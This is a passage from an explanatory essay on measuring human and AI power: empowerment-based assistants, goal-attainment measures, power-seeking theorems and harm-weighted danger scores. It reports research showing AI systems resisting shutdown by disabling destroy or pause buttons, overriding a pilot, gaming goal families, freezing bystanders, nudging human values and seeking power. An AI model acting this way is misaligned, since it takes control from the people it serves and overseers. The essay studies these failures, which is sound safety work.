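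This formula requires only records of what people wanted and what they got, so a company could calculate it for a system already in use. Suppose users of an assistant pursue ten equally likely goals, and a typical session fulfils two of the ten, so Q is 0.2. If users fulfil the goal they came for 80% of the time, the result is 1.2 bits. If their success rate falls to 50%, it drops to 0.32 bits.

But it is also 0.32 bits if the success rate falls to zero and the sessions fulfil two other goals instead. When a system reliably thwarts its users, the outcomes still carry information about what they wanted, as they did with the scrambled buttons. Anyone using the formula therefore has to check that P is higher than Q. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues also advise against training a system on the result, because that would corrupt the measurement.

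### Why stay neutral?

Heitzig and Potham stay neutral between goals mainly because we know too little about what people want, and they do not claim that all goals are equally good. People's goals change, their behaviour doesn't uniquely identify their goals, and predictions about them are always uncertain. A well-known alternative is the assistance game, in which an AI system tries to learn a person's true preferences while helping them. This approach assumes that such preferences exist and that the system can identify them. Measuring goal-attainment power requires only a list of goals that people might have, which a designer could build from general data about people, without data about any particular person.

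Heitzig and Potham also considered basing the measure on people's values or on a list of fundamental capabilities. To apply either, an AI system would need a deeper understanding of what things mean to people, and philosophers have found it difficult to agree on such a list. Heitzig and Potham present full neutrality as a working hypothesis, to find out whether an AI system that knows nothing about anyone's actual goals can still be useful.

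These are good reasons not to let a system guess what one person wants and discard everything else, but much weaker reasons to count a car crash as much as a train journey. Even if we are unsure whether a traveller prefers the bus or the bicycle, we can be confident that they don't want to crash.

Both papers mention ways of relaxing neutrality. Heitzig and Potham briefly consider weighting each goal by how plausible it is, and the 2026 paper suggests using probabilities that the system updates as it learns about people. Suppose a traveller has a 49.5% chance of wanting the bus, the same chance of wanting the bicycle, and a 1% chance of wanting a crash to film. If we multiply each goal by its probability before adding, then adding the car to {bus, bicycle} raises the score by 0.014 bits instead of 0.58. Adding the bicycle to {bus} still raises it by a full bit.

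In this example, weighting goals by plausibility gives the result that value-weighting was supposed to give, without a judgement about which goals are good. The two weightings can differ, though. Revenge is a common enough goal that it would keep a substantial weight. Practising an unpopular religion might get very little, and an AI system could then take that ability away while barely reducing the measured power of a typical person.

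### Choosing the family to suit the score

A system that can influence the goal family can raise a person's score without helping them. Suppose a person can attain four goals for certain, which gives a score of 2 bits. Adding 1,020 trivial goals, such as sitting in a chair with the hands in slightly different positions, would raise the score to 10 bits without changing the person's life. Neutrality makes this easier because it requires each trivial goal to count as much as a serious one.

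Heitzig and Potham warn that training could lead to wishful thinking, with "convenient" but inaccurate goal families. They also note that some goals come in many more variations than others, which could distort the score even if nobody intended it. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues point out that all their figures depend on the choice of goal family, and that a robot maximising goal-attainment power can game that choice. They leave the details and a possible remedy to another paper, and do not claim that any of their three measures is a safe objective on its own.

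As an alternative, Heitzig and Potham suggest making every state a goal, so that nobody has to choose the goals. The description of the world then determines the family of goals, and nobody can enlarge it without changing that description. But this brings back the individuation problem. On the switchboard, each of the 64 configurations that the person can reach in three moves would become a goal, so working switches would score 6 bits. Working doors would score 2.32 bits, and an assistant maximising the score would lock the doors again.

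## What happens when AI systems act on these measures of human power?

A measure of human power can be used to monitor an AI assistant, and can also be the assistant's objective. This objective is attractive because it lets the assistant help people without knowing what they want.

### Helping without knowing the goal

Du, Tiomkin and colleagues (2020), in *AvE*, gave an assistant the reward

ordinary reward + c × the person's empowerment,

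where the ordinary reward covers general requirements such as avoiding collisions, and c sets how much empowerment matters.

The first test of this used a grid where heavy blocks trapped a simulated person. The assistant could move the blocks but could not see where the person was trying to go. For comparison, other assistants used *goal inference*, which means guessing the person's goal from their movements and then helping them reach it. The table shows how often the person reached the goal and the average number of steps in successful trials.

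| Assistant | Person trapped in a corner | Person trapped in the centre |
|---|---|---|
| Infers the goal from two candidates, one of them right | 100%, 4.35 steps | 100%, 2.57 steps |
| Infers the goal from two candidates, both wrong | 92%, 4.51 steps | 55%, 3.3 steps |
| Infers the goal from every cell on the grid | 90%, 4.35 steps | 50%, 2.27 steps |
| Raises empowerment | 100%, 5.24 steps | 100%, 4.8 steps |

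The assistant that inferred the person's goal failed when it moved a block on top of the real goal. The person then waited beside the block, which gave the assistant no new clue, so it never corrected its mistake. An assistant that raised the person's empowerment instead was slower but avoided this mistake.

Du and colleagues then tested 20 people on Lunar Lander, a difficult video game about landing a spacecraft between two flags. A copilot that could not see the flags shared the controls. Empowerment takes too long to compute during play, so they replaced it with the variance of the lander's final positions in ten random simulated flights. Variance measures how far apart the positions are, so two distant positions can score higher than a dozen nearby ones. People landed successfully 33% of the time with this copilot and 17% with one trained without the bonus. They also said it made the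 game easier. They rated it higher for control, but that difference was not statistically significant after correcting for the number of questions.

When c was too high, the copilot overrode the pilot and hovered. A lander can go almost anywhere while it is in the air but not once it has landed, so the copilot had an incentive to prevent the landing the pilot was attempting.

Franzmeyer, Malinowski and Henriques (2021), in *Learning Altruistic Behaviours in Reinforcement Learning without External Rewards*, found a similar failure with a simpler measure. Their helper maximised the number of states that another agent, the leader, could reach within a given number of moves. In one grid, the leader could get to an apple only if the helper stood on a switch that held a door open. In another, the door was always open and the apple was at the end of a narrow corridor, so the helper only had to keep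 out of the way. A helper that looked far enough ahead and gave enough weight to the future did the right thing in both grids. A helper with a short horizon could instead block the corridor, because the leader can reach few states from a dead end.

They ran Du and colleagues' method on the same grids, looking 1, 3 or 12 moves ahead. The agent opened the door only when it looked 3 moves ahead and left the corridor clear only when it looked 1 move ahead, so none of these horizons worked for both. This is a serious practical problem because a designer who doesn't know what people want can't easily tell which horizon will suit them.

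For larger games, Franzmeyer and colleagues used a quicker estimate, the entropy of the leader's next action. In a foraging game where two agents had to cooperate to pick each apple, a helper trained this way did about as well as one trained on the leader's reward. In a game of tag, such helpers protected the leader better than those trained on its reward, perhaps because they got feedback at every moment and not only when someone caught the leader. But this estimate is high when the leader is undecided and close to zero when one choice is clearly best, as it would be for a footballer in front of an open goal. A helper could therefore raise it by making the best choice less obvious.

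*Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* (2024) replaced simulated futures with learned predictions. Its assistant receives a larger reward the more the person's action helps predict later states, beyond what can be predicted from the current state and the assistant's own action. Like Song and colleagues' method for language models, this reward measures effective empowerment.

### Language models that stop at decisions

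*Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans* (Ellis, Myers and colleagues, 2025) applied the idea to assistants that suggest code. Programmers often accept a long suggestion and then have to fix the part the assistant guessed wrong. Ellis and colleagues reasoned that when a programmer's next words are easy to predict, typing them has little influence on the finished program. They therefore trained assistants to write the predictable parts and stop when the programmer has a decision to make.

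Their method cuts an existing program at a random point and uses a language model to estimate how likely each following piece of text is. The assistant learns to write the longest continuation whose overall probability stays above a threshold. If the next four pieces have probabilities of 0.99, 0.95, 0.9 and 0.5, the running product is 0.99, 0.94, 0.85 and then 0.42, so with a threshold of 0.8 the assistant learns to write three pieces and stop. The training requires no ratings from people, and the 4,138 programs in the training data also came from a language model.

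In tests with simulated programmers, these assistants raised the success rate on hard problems by an average of 192% over assistants trained to write continuations regardless of where the decisions fell. Ellis and colleagues also ran a double-blind study with 18 people, using Llama-3.1-8B, a small and now old model. The baseline was the same model without the extra training, limited to short suggestions.

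| | Empowerment training | Baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Suggestions per person | 208 | 333 |
| Average length | 43.6 characters | 82.2 characters |
| Suggestions accepted | 8.08% | 6.18% |
| Characters deleted per accepted suggestion | 9.56 | 12.91 |

People preferred the trained assistant 78% of the time. They accepted a larger share of its suggestions but fewer in total, about 17 per person compared with 21. This is good evidence that programmers like an assistant that interrupts less, but weaker evidence about their power, because each person used each assistant for only 15 minutes and nobody measured what they could do afterwards.

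The method could also encourage the kind of dependence Oberman's driver has. An assistant trained this way would take over the driver's turns on a familiar route, because they are as predictable as routine code.

### Gains for one person, losses for another

Each of these assistants serves one person. Yang, Cakmak and colleagues (2025), in *When Assisting One Disempowers Another*, added a bystander, a second person in the same space whom the assistant is not trying to help. They generated 400 small grids with walls and boxes, where the user and the bystander each walked to a series of goals. Some assistants maximised the user's empowerment, and others inferred the user's goal. Yang and colleagues counted a bystander as disempowered if the bystander's total empowerment over the run was lower than with an assistant that acted at random.

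| What the assistant could do | Maximises user's empowerment | Infers user's goal |
|---|---|---|
| Push nearby boxes | 43% | 49% |
| Push or pull nearby boxes | 56% | 61% |
| Move any box | 31% | 58% |
| Move any box and freeze the bystander | 27% | 96% |

Each percentage is the share of grids in which the bystander lost any empowerment, however little. If the assistant's help were as likely to raise the bystander's empowerment as to lower it, the rate would be about 50%, so the range of 27% to 56% doesn't show that empowering one person usually disempowers another. With the two assistants that could move any box, most bystanders were no worse off. The 96% rate, however, is far too high to be due to chance.

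Yang and colleagues suggest that the goal-inferring assistant froze the bystander because the bystander's movements interfered with the user's goal. They calculated the user's empowerment by assuming that the bystander moved at random, so the empowerment-based assistant already allowed for interference and had less reason to prevent it. If so, it froze the bystander less often partly because of this simplified assumption, and a better model of the bystander might have given it more reason to freeze them.

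The harm in individual grids could still be severe. One assistant that could push boxes but not pull them ended up standing on the bystander's goal for the rest of the run. In another grid, boxes trapped the bystander in a corner from the start, and the assistant left the bystander there because moving the boxes would not have helped the user.

One possible remedy is to maximise the sum of both people's empowerment. Yang and colleagues tried this in 106 grids where the original objective had disempowered the bystander. The bystander's empowerment rose in 52% of them and did not change significantly in the rest, but the user earned significantly less reward.

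A sum also allows an assistant to take everything from one person if another gains more. Heitzig and Potham combine people's power differently:

aggregate power = −log₂ Σ 2^(−ξ × power of each person),

where ξ sets how strongly the formula protects the least powerful. Suppose two people have 1 bit each and ξ is 1. The terms are 1/2 and 1/2, which add up to 1, so the aggregate is 0. If one person drops to 0 bits, their term alone is 1, and the aggregate stays below 0 however powerful the other becomes. The assistant could therefore never justify taking one person's last choice between two options by giving more to the other. With a larger population, ξ has to be larger to guarantee this.

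### What a goal-attainment objective would encourage

Heitzig and Potham tested their objective in 2025 with a robot and a simulated person behind a locked door. Every open cell counted as a possible goal, and the robot had no information about which one the person wanted. In all five training runs, it learned to fetch the key, unlock the door and move out of the way. Their other results are predictions from small mathematical models, and nobody has yet tested them with real people.

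A robot maximising goal-attainment power would limit how many options it offers, because this measure depends on how reliably people get what they want, and too many options can reduce it. Suppose a person is ten times as likely to pick the option they want as any particular alternative. With an exponent of 2, they have 0.73 bits of power with two options, 1.47 with nine, which is the best number, and −0.25 with a hundred. An assistant maximising empowerment would offer all hundred. Even with nine options, the person gets what they want only 56% of the time, so they may still find the menu overwhelming.

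The robot should also ask for confirmation once and then obey. For a person who gives the wrong answer one time in ten, and a discount of 0.99 for each step of delay, Heitzig and Potham's formula gives a capability of 0.89 if the robot obeys the first order, 0.96 if it asks once and slightly less if it asks twice. The robot should also make binding commitments about how it will respond to commands, because people can plan better when they know what it will do.

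Other predictions are more worrying. If the robot has a pause button and a destroy button, it will usually leave the pause button working but disable the destroy button, because being destroyed would deprive people of its help permanently rather than for a while. It may also disable the pause button if its help makes a very large difference. The more useful the robot considers itself, the stronger its reason to prevent people from switching it off, which is a serious fault in an objective meant to keep people in control.

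The robot might also give people false beliefs about one another, if those beliefs led them to cooperate and reach more of their goals. Heitzig and Potham suggest penalizing the robot for making people's expectations less accurate. To limit dependence on the robot, they suggest making it plan as if it might one day start acting at random or reducing people's power. It would then have a reason to leave people able to manage without it.

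### Is human empowerment a safe target?

Contributors to AI-safety forums have debated whether an AI system could safely maximise human empowerment. Critics point out that people often restrict their own options for good reasons, such as when they put fences at the top of stairs, control the sale of dangerous drugs and ban many weapons. An assistant that treated every restriction as a loss might remove all of these safeguards.

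Defenders reply that the critics consider only the short run. Death, injury and addiction remove far more options than a fence does, so an assistant maximising long-run empowerment would put up the fence. The assistant would also help someone commit in advance to avoiding an addictive drug.

The critics answer that this works only if the assistant expects people to make mistakes. A perfectly rational person would never fall down the stairs by accident, so they would lose a little empowerment from the fence and gain nothing.

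Suppose a child upstairs, behind a safety fence, has eight things to do, or 3 bits of empowerment. Removing the fence adds a ninth, falling, which raises this to 3.17 bits, but a child who falls has 0 bits from then on. If the assistant adds up the child's empowerment over all future days, with a discount factor of 0.99 a day, keeping the fence scores higher whenever the daily chance of a fall without it exceeds about 1 in 1,750. The long horizon therefore makes the assistant very cautious, as the defenders say. But if the calculation assumes that the child never falls by mistake, removing the fence always scores higher, however long the horizon.

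One defender responds that the assistant doesn't need a model of human irrationality. It should calculate the child's empowerment using its own knowledge of the world instead of the child's, and it knows that stairs are dangerous. This doesn't fully answer the objection, because to predict that the child will fall, the assistant has to predict the child's mistakes. But the critics go too far when they suggest that building a model of human irrationality is most of the difficulty of making AI safe. Accident statistics would be enough to predict falls on stairs. Drugs are harder, since the assistant would have to distinguish people who will become addicted from people who won't.

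Weapons raise a different problem, because most of the harm falls on others. Instructions for building a nuclear bomb in a garage might raise their owner's empowerment even in the long run, so the assistant has to count everybody's power to detect the loss to other people. Heitzig and Potham expect their robot to be even less likely to give someone the means to harm others than the means to harm themselves, because their formula gives extra weight to the people left with the least power.

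Critics also argue that people sometimes want to give up options, as when a tourist boards a submarine, a protester asks to be tied to a tree, or a pilot wants to land. An assistant with a very long horizon might never let anyone spend money, because savings keep more options open, while one with a short horizon would ignore the consequences of spending it. Du and colleagues' hovering copilot is the critics' best evidence. Defenders attribute the hovering to a badly chosen setting, but a target is unsafe to maximise if its safety depends on choosing the right setting.

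Measuring attainable goals should reduce this problem, because the goal of landing would have a capability of zero if the copilot never allowed a landing. It would not eliminate the problem, because the robot also counts the power that people lose after they land.

### Removing options and changing tastes

An assistant that has to balance people's options against what they want must estimate what they want, which exposes it to the faults of value-weighted measures. For example, one such measure averages the value of each type's best option. Once there is a train, the bus and the bicycle add nothing to that average, so an assistant using this measure would remove them if running them cost anything.

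The assistant can also raise the score by changing how people value their options instead of changing the options themselves. The menu {bus, bicycle} scores 0.6, and building the railway would raise this to 0.9. Persuading every traveller that the bus was perfect, worth 1, would raise it to 1.0 without any new transport, and advertising usually costs less than a railway.

Mitelut, Smith and Vamplew (2023), in *Intent-aligned AI systems deplete human agency*, argue that this could happen even with a truthful AI system that is trying to give people what they want. They support the argument with some very simple simulations. In the first, a person chooses at random among four actions, which pay as follows:

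| Chance of a reward | Size of the reward | Average |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1 | 1 |
| 25% | 4 | 1 |
| 10% | 10 | 1 |
| 1% | 100 | 1 |

All four actions are equally good in the long run. An AI system watches and estimates each action's value, moving the estimate a tenth of the way towards every new result. Over 10,000 steps, it rated the four actions best 23%, 28%, 31% and 18% of the time, instead of 25% each. The rare reward of 100 raises the estimate for its action by about 10, but after 22 failures the estimate is back below 1, so the action looks bad to the system most of the time.

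Next, Mitelut and colleagues let the person's values drift at random, without any AI influence, and the person kept choosing all four actions fairly often. They then added an AI system that recommended whichever action it thought the person valued most and slightly raised the value of that action. This increase was only 1/200 the size of the random influence, yet the person ended up choosing a single action almost exclusively.

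Such a small nudge can have this effect because random influences mostly cancel out. Ten thousand random pushes of size 1, up or down, typically leave a net push of about 100. Ten thousand nudges of 0.005 in the same direction add up to 50, and the AI system keeps nudging whichever action is already ahead.

The person's total reward was higher with the AI system than without it, so a measure based on the value of the best option would have recorded an improvement. A plain count would have recorded no change, because all four actions were still available. Mitelut and colleagues describe the result as a loss of options, but the person lost the inclination to choose them, not the options themselves. Effective empowerment might have detected this, since it depends on the actions a person takes.

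Mitelut and colleagues tried two remedies. Giving the AI system only the person's original values reduced the effect, but the system still nudged the person towards the choice it favoured. A hard limit on how far the system could change any value worked better, although they call this result trivial.

The simulations show how a small, consistent influence can build up, but they don't test whether real AI systems have such an influence, because Mitelut and colleagues built it into the model. They also gave the simulated person no way to notice the influence or react against it.

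### Who supplies the values?

Mitelut and colleagues propose their own value-weighted measure to protect people's options. It adds up the values of a person's goals, counting only those that promote well-being. A plain sum would let a large gain on one goal justify the loss of another, so they apply a penalty factor to the value of any goal that an action makes worse.

Suppose the factor is 0.5, and taking the bus and cycling are each worth 0.5, for a total of 1. An action that raises the bus to 0.7 and lowers cycling to 0.4 scores 0.7 + 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.9, so an assistant would reject it. But an action that raises the bus to 1.1 and abolishes cycling scores 1.1 + 0.5 × 0 = 1.1, so the assistant would accept it. The penalty discourages partial losses but has no effect on complete ones, because zero times any factor is zero. Subtracting a fixed amount for every lost goal would fix this.

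Somebody still has to decide which goals promote well-being and how much each is worth. Mitelut and colleagues suggest starting with the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, which has the advantage that governments have already agreed on it. They also argue that people are poor judges of their own control over events, so AI systems should increasingly evaluate it for them. That seems unwise when the same system can influence what people value, because it would be assessing the effects of its own influence.

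Du and colleagues' grid gives some idea of what happens when an assistant has the wrong values. Goal inference is an extreme form of value-weighting that puts almost all the weight on the goals that seem likely. It worked best when one of two candidate goals was right, but often failed to help the person in the centre when neither was right.

Staying uncertain about the values can protect against such mistakes. Suppose there is a 5% chance that a traveller is terrified of trains, which would make the train worthless to them. Keeping the bus and the bicycle then adds 0.05 × 0.6, or 0.03, to the average value of the menu. An assistant that takes this chance into account will keep them if removing them would gain less than 0.03, while one that is certain about the train will remove them for any gain at all. But the assistant can allow only for possibilities its model includes. When Du and colleagues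 left the real goal off the list of candidates, the assistant could not have found it however long it watched the person.

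## Should an AI agent's own power be weighted by value?

When an assistant acts for people, their values are the ones that matter. It is less clear whose values matter, if anyone's, when we measure an AI agent's own power. The answer depends on whether we want to predict what the agent will do or limit the damage it could do.

### Predicting an agent with unknown goals

Tarsney argues that power in one ordinary sense, the ability to get what you want, can't help us predict the behaviour of an agent whose goals we don't know, because we would need to know the goals to calculate the power. For this purpose, an agent's power can depend on how wide a range of outcomes it could bring about, but not on which outcomes they are. Such a measure can't rank {train} above {car without brakes}, since an agent with unknown goals is as likely to want one as the other.

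With three outcomes, we can draw Tarsney's menus on a triangle whose corners are the bus, the bicycle and the train. Every point in the triangle is a lottery, and the closer it lies to a corner, the more likely that outcome is. The centre gives each outcome a chance of one in three. A menu is a region of the triangle. The menu {train} is a single corner, {bus, bicycle} is the side between those two corners (because the agent can toss a coin with any bias), and a free choice of all three is the whole triangle.

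Tarsney defines four ways in which one region can offer more power than another. For each, he works out what a "random agent" would choose. This agent maximises its expected utility. Its utility function is drawn from a symmetric distribution that gives every pattern of utilities some chance and almost never produces an agent indifferent to everything.

| Relation | Condition | Choice of a random agent |
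|---|---|---|
| Inclusion | The larger region contains the smaller one and something more | More likely the larger |
| Interiority | The smaller region lies inside the larger one without touching its edge | Almost certainly the larger |
| Permuted inclusion | Inclusion holds after some corners swap labels | At least as likely the larger |
| Permuted interiority | Interiority holds after some corners swap labels | More likely the larger |

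Inclusion doesn't guarantee that an agent will choose the larger menu, because its favourite lottery may be on both. An agent that likes the bus best gains nothing when {bus, bicycle} grows to include the train. Under interiority, the agent's favourite lottery on the smaller menu lies some distance from the edge of the region covered by the larger menu. The agent can shift a little probability from an outcome it likes less to one it likes more without leaving that region, so any agent that isn't indifferent between all outcomes does better with the larger menu.

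Swapping labels lets us compare regions in different parts of the triangle, but the prediction is weaker. Suppose one action leads to a fixed lottery with a 1/2 chance of the bus, 1/3 of the bicycle and 1/6 of the train. Another action lets the agent choose between two lotteries. The first gives the bus, bicycle and train chances of 1/3, 1/2 and 1/6, and the second gives them chances of 1/6, 2/3 and 1/6. If the bus and the bicycle swap labels, the fixed lottery becomes the first of these two, so the second action offers more power by permuted inclusion. But a random agent is equally likely to take either action, because it will take the fixed lottery if it prefers the bus to the bicycle and the other action if it prefers the bicycle.

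These relations cover several things that AI researchers expect most agents to want. Free information is an example, because an agent that looks at a timetable can still do what it would have done anyway. Money, energy and computing power come close to interiority if they make the agent better at pursuing whatever goal it has.

The relations also imply that agents will take risks for power. Suppose an agent could get 0.5 from its current menu and 0.9 from a larger one, but trying to reach the larger menu might leave it with an outcome worth 0. It will try as long as the chance of failure is below about 44%.

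### No complete ranking predicts choice

Most pairs of menus don't satisfy any of the four relations. A number such as empowerment or POWER would rank these pairs too, but Tarsney proves that no ranking of all menus can predict what random agents will choose in every case.

Two menus are enough for the proof. Suppose there are four possible outcomes. On the first menu, the agent can remove any one outcome, leaving the other three equally likely. On the second, it can raise the probability of any one outcome to 1/2, leaving the other three at 1/6 each.

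An agent that is easy to please finds three of the outcomes perfect and one worthless. If it removes the worthless one, it gets an expected value of 1. If it boosts a perfect one, the worthless outcome still has a 1/6 chance, so it gets 5/6. An agent that is hard to please finds only one outcome perfect and the rest worthless. It gets 1/3 if it removes a worthless outcome and 1/2 if it boosts the perfect one.

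If every agent is easy to please, but each outcome is equally likely to be the worthless one, the distribution is symmetric and everybody chooses to remove. If every agent is hard to please, the distribution can also be symmetric, but everybody chooses to boost. A ranking that puts either menu on top, or treats them as equal, is therefore wrong about at least one of these populations. (Tarsney's definition of a random agent requires every utility function to have some chance, but we can add a tiny chance of the others without changing the result.)

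The measures in earlier sections do disagree about these menus:

| | Remove one outcome | Boost one outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Easy-to-please agent | 1 | 5/6 |
| Hard-to-please agent | 1/3 | 1/2 |
| POWER, uniform independent rewards | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Empowerment | 0.42 bits | 0.21 bits |
| Goal-attainment power, exponent 2, each outcome a goal | −1.17 bits | 0 bits |

Empowerment favours removing, goal-attainment power favours boosting, and POWER is the same for both. All three calculations are correct. The usefulness of each kind of control depends on how many outcomes the agent would be happy with, and we cannot infer that from symmetry.

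The gap matters less if an agent could gain *absolute power*, meaning the ability to bring about any outcome for certain. No expected-utility maximiser can do better, and Tarsney shows that nearly absolute power is nearly as attractive. Suppose an agent could give any of the four outcomes a 95% chance, with the remaining 5% split equally among the others. The hard-to-please agent would get 0.95, far more than either menu offers. The easy-to-please agent would get 0.983, slightly less than it could get by removing the worthless outcome, so even this much power isn't every agent's first choice.

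Tarsney therefore thinks that power-seeking is easier to predict for an AI system with a good chance of controlling nearly everything. In a world like ours, with many competing parties, even the most powerful party can't get close to absolute power, and trying to gain more power often means taking risks or giving up a quiet life. Knowing that power is useful may then not help much in predicting what an agent will do.

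### Is it trivial that agents want power?

In *Instrumental Divergence*, Gallow objects that some definitions of power make its usefulness a truism. If power is the ability to pursue your ends effectively without giving anything up, it is useful by definition. But birthday candles and the ability to dance the Macarena are useful in the same sense if having them requires no sacrifice, and nobody expects AI systems to seek either one.

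Defining power as having more options avoids the truism, but Gallow doubts that power in this sense is always useful. More options take longer to consider, and other people may resent whoever has them. Even something useful may not be worth pursuing. Gallow would find a billion dollars helpful but is unlikely to try to become a billionaire, because of the work involved and the chance of failure. Similarly, an AI agent whose only goal is to bring you milk as soon as possible would be irrational to stop and build up resources on the way to the shop.

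Tarsney replies that simple results can still be informative. Unlike the definition that Gallow calls trivial, Tarsney's relations don't refer to the agent's own ends, and they imply that agents will make sacrifices and take risks to gain power. This seems a good answer to the triviality charge. But how much an agent will sacrifice still depends on its goals, so Gallow is right that usefulness alone doesn't show what an agent will pursue.

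Gallow also uses random goals, but finds less convergence. In a single choice between two acts, a random agent is equally likely to prefer either. In more complicated choices, random agents are biased towards leaving less to chance, keeping their present desires, and having more choices later. The bias against chance arises because a lottery averages good and bad outcomes, whereas a sure outcome can be very good or very bad for a random agent. The act that leaves least to chance is therefore the most likely to be best and the most likely to be worst. The effect can be small. In Gallow's example with three acts, the act that leaves least to chance is best about 38% of the time, compared with 33% and 29% for the others.

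Much of the disagreement comes from how the two philosophers describe outcomes. Tarsney's argument about survival assumes that an agent that does nothing could produce the same outcome as one that no longer exists. Gallow's outcomes include which act the agent chose, because an agent might care about that. Two acts can then never share an outcome, and one menu never contains another. The same difficulty arose when we described fasting and starving as different options. Even the simplest comparison of power therefore depends on which differences the agent cares about.

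### From theorems to real systems

Predicting that AI agents will take control from people requires showing much more than that power is useful. Thorstad separates three claims: that power would help an agent achieve most goals, that most agents will pursue it, and that they will pursue it far enough to disempower humanity permanently. Money would help Thorstad achieve many goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank to get it, because he also cares about other people and the rule of law. In his view, the power-seeking theorems support claims about keeping options open and avoiding shutdown, but not the third claim.

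Thorstad's main objection to Turner and colleagues' theorem is to how it counts rearrangements of rewards. Suppose he can help an old lady across the road, rob her, blackmail her or murder her, and he values these at 1, −100, −150 and −500. We can assign these four values to the acts in 24 ways, and in 18 of them one of the crimes comes out best. But that doesn't make him likely to commit a crime, or lucky to have turned out honest, because he didn't get his values by a random draw from the 24. An AI system doesn't get its values by a random draw either, so to predict what it will do, we need to know which values its training is likely to produce.

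*What power-seeking theorems do not show* (Thorstad, 2024) makes the same point about an older model by Tsvi Benson-Tilsen and Nate Soares. In this model, an agent moves resources between regions of the universe, one of which contains humanity. If the state of humanity's region can matter to the agent by at most c, the agent will take resources from it whenever it can easily do so and gain more than c elsewhere. Thorstad observes that the agent's designers choose how much the region matters to it and could make it matter a great deal. He also objects that the agents in the theorems are clever enough to overpower humanity but too simple to understand why they shouldn't.

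That complaint is weaker, because an agent can understand a moral reason without acting on it. In his newer paper, Thorstad asked GPT-4o, now an old model, whether it would give everyone tumours to cure cancer faster, and it refused on moral grounds. The refusal shows that the model could recognise the moral reasons, but a refusal in conversation is poor evidence of what a much more capable system would do with real power.

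Tarsney doesn't claim that real AI agents will have random goals, so he and Thorstad disagree less than it may seem. If we know something about an agent's goals, we should use it, for example by calculating POWER with a distribution based on the agent's training. That is a form of value-weighting that uses the values the agent probably has, not the ones we think it should have. It also makes sense to keep some weight on the symmetric distribution in case we have misjudged the agent. As Tarsney notes, even a 50% chance that the first superintelligent agent would seek power is more than enough to worry about.

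### Harmful options matter most

To limit what an AI agent could do, we need to know about even the options it will probably never use. Sen's argument about the defective car leads to the wrong conclusion here. It implies that the ability to cut off a town's water would add nothing to an agent's power, because no reasonable preference ranks cutting off the water above leaving it on.

Suppose an AI agent works for a water company and has 1,000 harmless options, such as sending reports and ordering parts. The best of them is worth 0.7 on a scale of usefulness. An engineer then gives it control of the main valve, which doesn't help with its work but would let it cut off water to 20,000 people.

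| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Number of options | 1,000 | 1,001 |
| Empowerment | 9.966 bits | 9.967 bits |
| Value of the best option | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| People it could leave without water | 0 | 20,000 |

Weighting options by how good they are hides the change completely. Attainable utility preservation would also fail to penalize the change if all its auxiliary goals were harmless and the valve didn't help with any of them, because no attainable utility would change. Designers who choose only sensible goals for the penalty could therefore leave the agent free to acquire dangerous abilities.

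Counting includes the valve, but the valve adds no more to the agent's measured power than the ability to order one more kind of part. This is barely better than ignoring the valve, since a safety team watching the agent's empowerment would hardly notice a rise of 0.001 bits.

A traveller can choose not to drive a car that has no brakes, but with the valve, the AI agent decides and the town bears the consequences. The town's position is closer to that of the person in Foster's example, who should judge a menu by its worst option because a mortal enemy picks from it.

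### Weighting by harm

We could instead weight each option by the harm it would do to people. The simplest version scores a menu by its most harmful option:

danger(M) = max h(x),

where h(x) is the average harm that option x would cause, allowing for the chance that it fails. The valve raises the score from 0 to 20,000, if we measure harm by the number of people without water for a day. Adding another thousand kinds of report leaves the score unchanged.

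This assumes the worst about the agent's intentions, which is too cautious for deciding whether to give it an ability that is also useful. Suppose that controlling the valve would help the company as much as sparing 10 people a day without water, and that the agent has a probability q of doing as much harm as it can. The company gains on average if

(1 − q) × 10 > q × 20,000,

or if q is below about 1 in 2,000. The decision therefore requires both a value weight and a harm weight, as well as an estimate of what the agent is likely to do.

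One advantage of weighting by harm is that people agree more about what is terrible than about what is best. But somebody still has to compare different harms, such as a day without water and the publication of everyone's medical records, and choose a baseline to measure them against. For example, an AI system that runs a hospital ventilator could kill the patient by stopping. This counts as harm if the baseline is a ventilator that works normally, but not if the baseline is having no ventilator.

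The measure also requires a good estimate of what the agent could do, including plans with many steps and abilities it has never shown, which records of its normal behaviour may not reveal. For a very capable agent, the most harmful option might be a global catastrophe from almost any starting point. The score would then be useless for comparing situations, just as empowerment is when an agent can reach every state within its horizon. Accounting for the chance that the agent fails helps only if someone can estimate that chance.

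We could avoid comparing every kind of harm by measuring only how much power people would lose. Suppose each resident can normally attain eight goals for certain, but could attain only two without water. Their goal-attainment power would fall from 3 bits to 1, so the agent could take 2 bits from each resident. This measure requires a list of human goals but doesn't depend on the agent's goals. It would miss injuries that cause pain without taking away options, so it measures threats to human control better than harm in general.

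### Power over others

The valve example shows that an agent's own options can be a poor guide to its effect on other people's options. Tarsney gives a harmless example in which a group of friends ordering pizza are all so deferential that they would go along with anyone's suggestion. Each has absolute power over the toppings, yet nobody's power reduces anyone else's. One person's power limits another's when they want different things and won't give way.

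Harris and a co-author studied this rivalry in a three-part series of posts that ended in 2022 with *Instrumental convergence: scale and physical interactions*. They extended POWER to two agents, a simulated human and an AI. The human first learned the best policy for each of many reward functions while the AI moved at random. The AI then learned the best response to each of those fixed policies. This setup represents an AI that learns much faster than people do. Each agent's POWER in a state was the average value it could expect there, across many pairs of reward functions.

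The agents moved around small grids. When their goals were unrelated, situations that were good for one still tended to be bad for the other. On a three-by-three grid, the correlation between their POWER scores was about −0.5. It reached zero only when the correlation between their rewards was about 0.2, so the agents needed some shared interest to avoid conflict. When their goals were identical, the human's score was slightly higher with the AI in the centre and the human in a corner (0.921) than with the positions reversed (0.914), so the human benefited more from the AI's freedom of movement than from the human's own.

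The conflict between agents with unrelated goals is partly built into this model. The agents could pass through each other, but their rewards depended on both positions, so each time the AI moved, the human faced a new set of rewards. The human also couldn't adapt to the AI, which made the human easy to exploit. The experiments show that unrelated goals can lead to conflict, but not how often they would in the real world.

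A test in a 31-cell maze comes closer to physical control. Harris and a co-author barred the agents from occupying the same cell. This reduced the conflict when the agents were short-sighted, because both preferred to keep out of each other's way, but worsened it when they were far-sighted. The AI's POWER was highest when the human was in a dead-end corridor and the AI was close enough to block the exit. This advantage appeared quite suddenly as the researchers made the agents more far-sighted.

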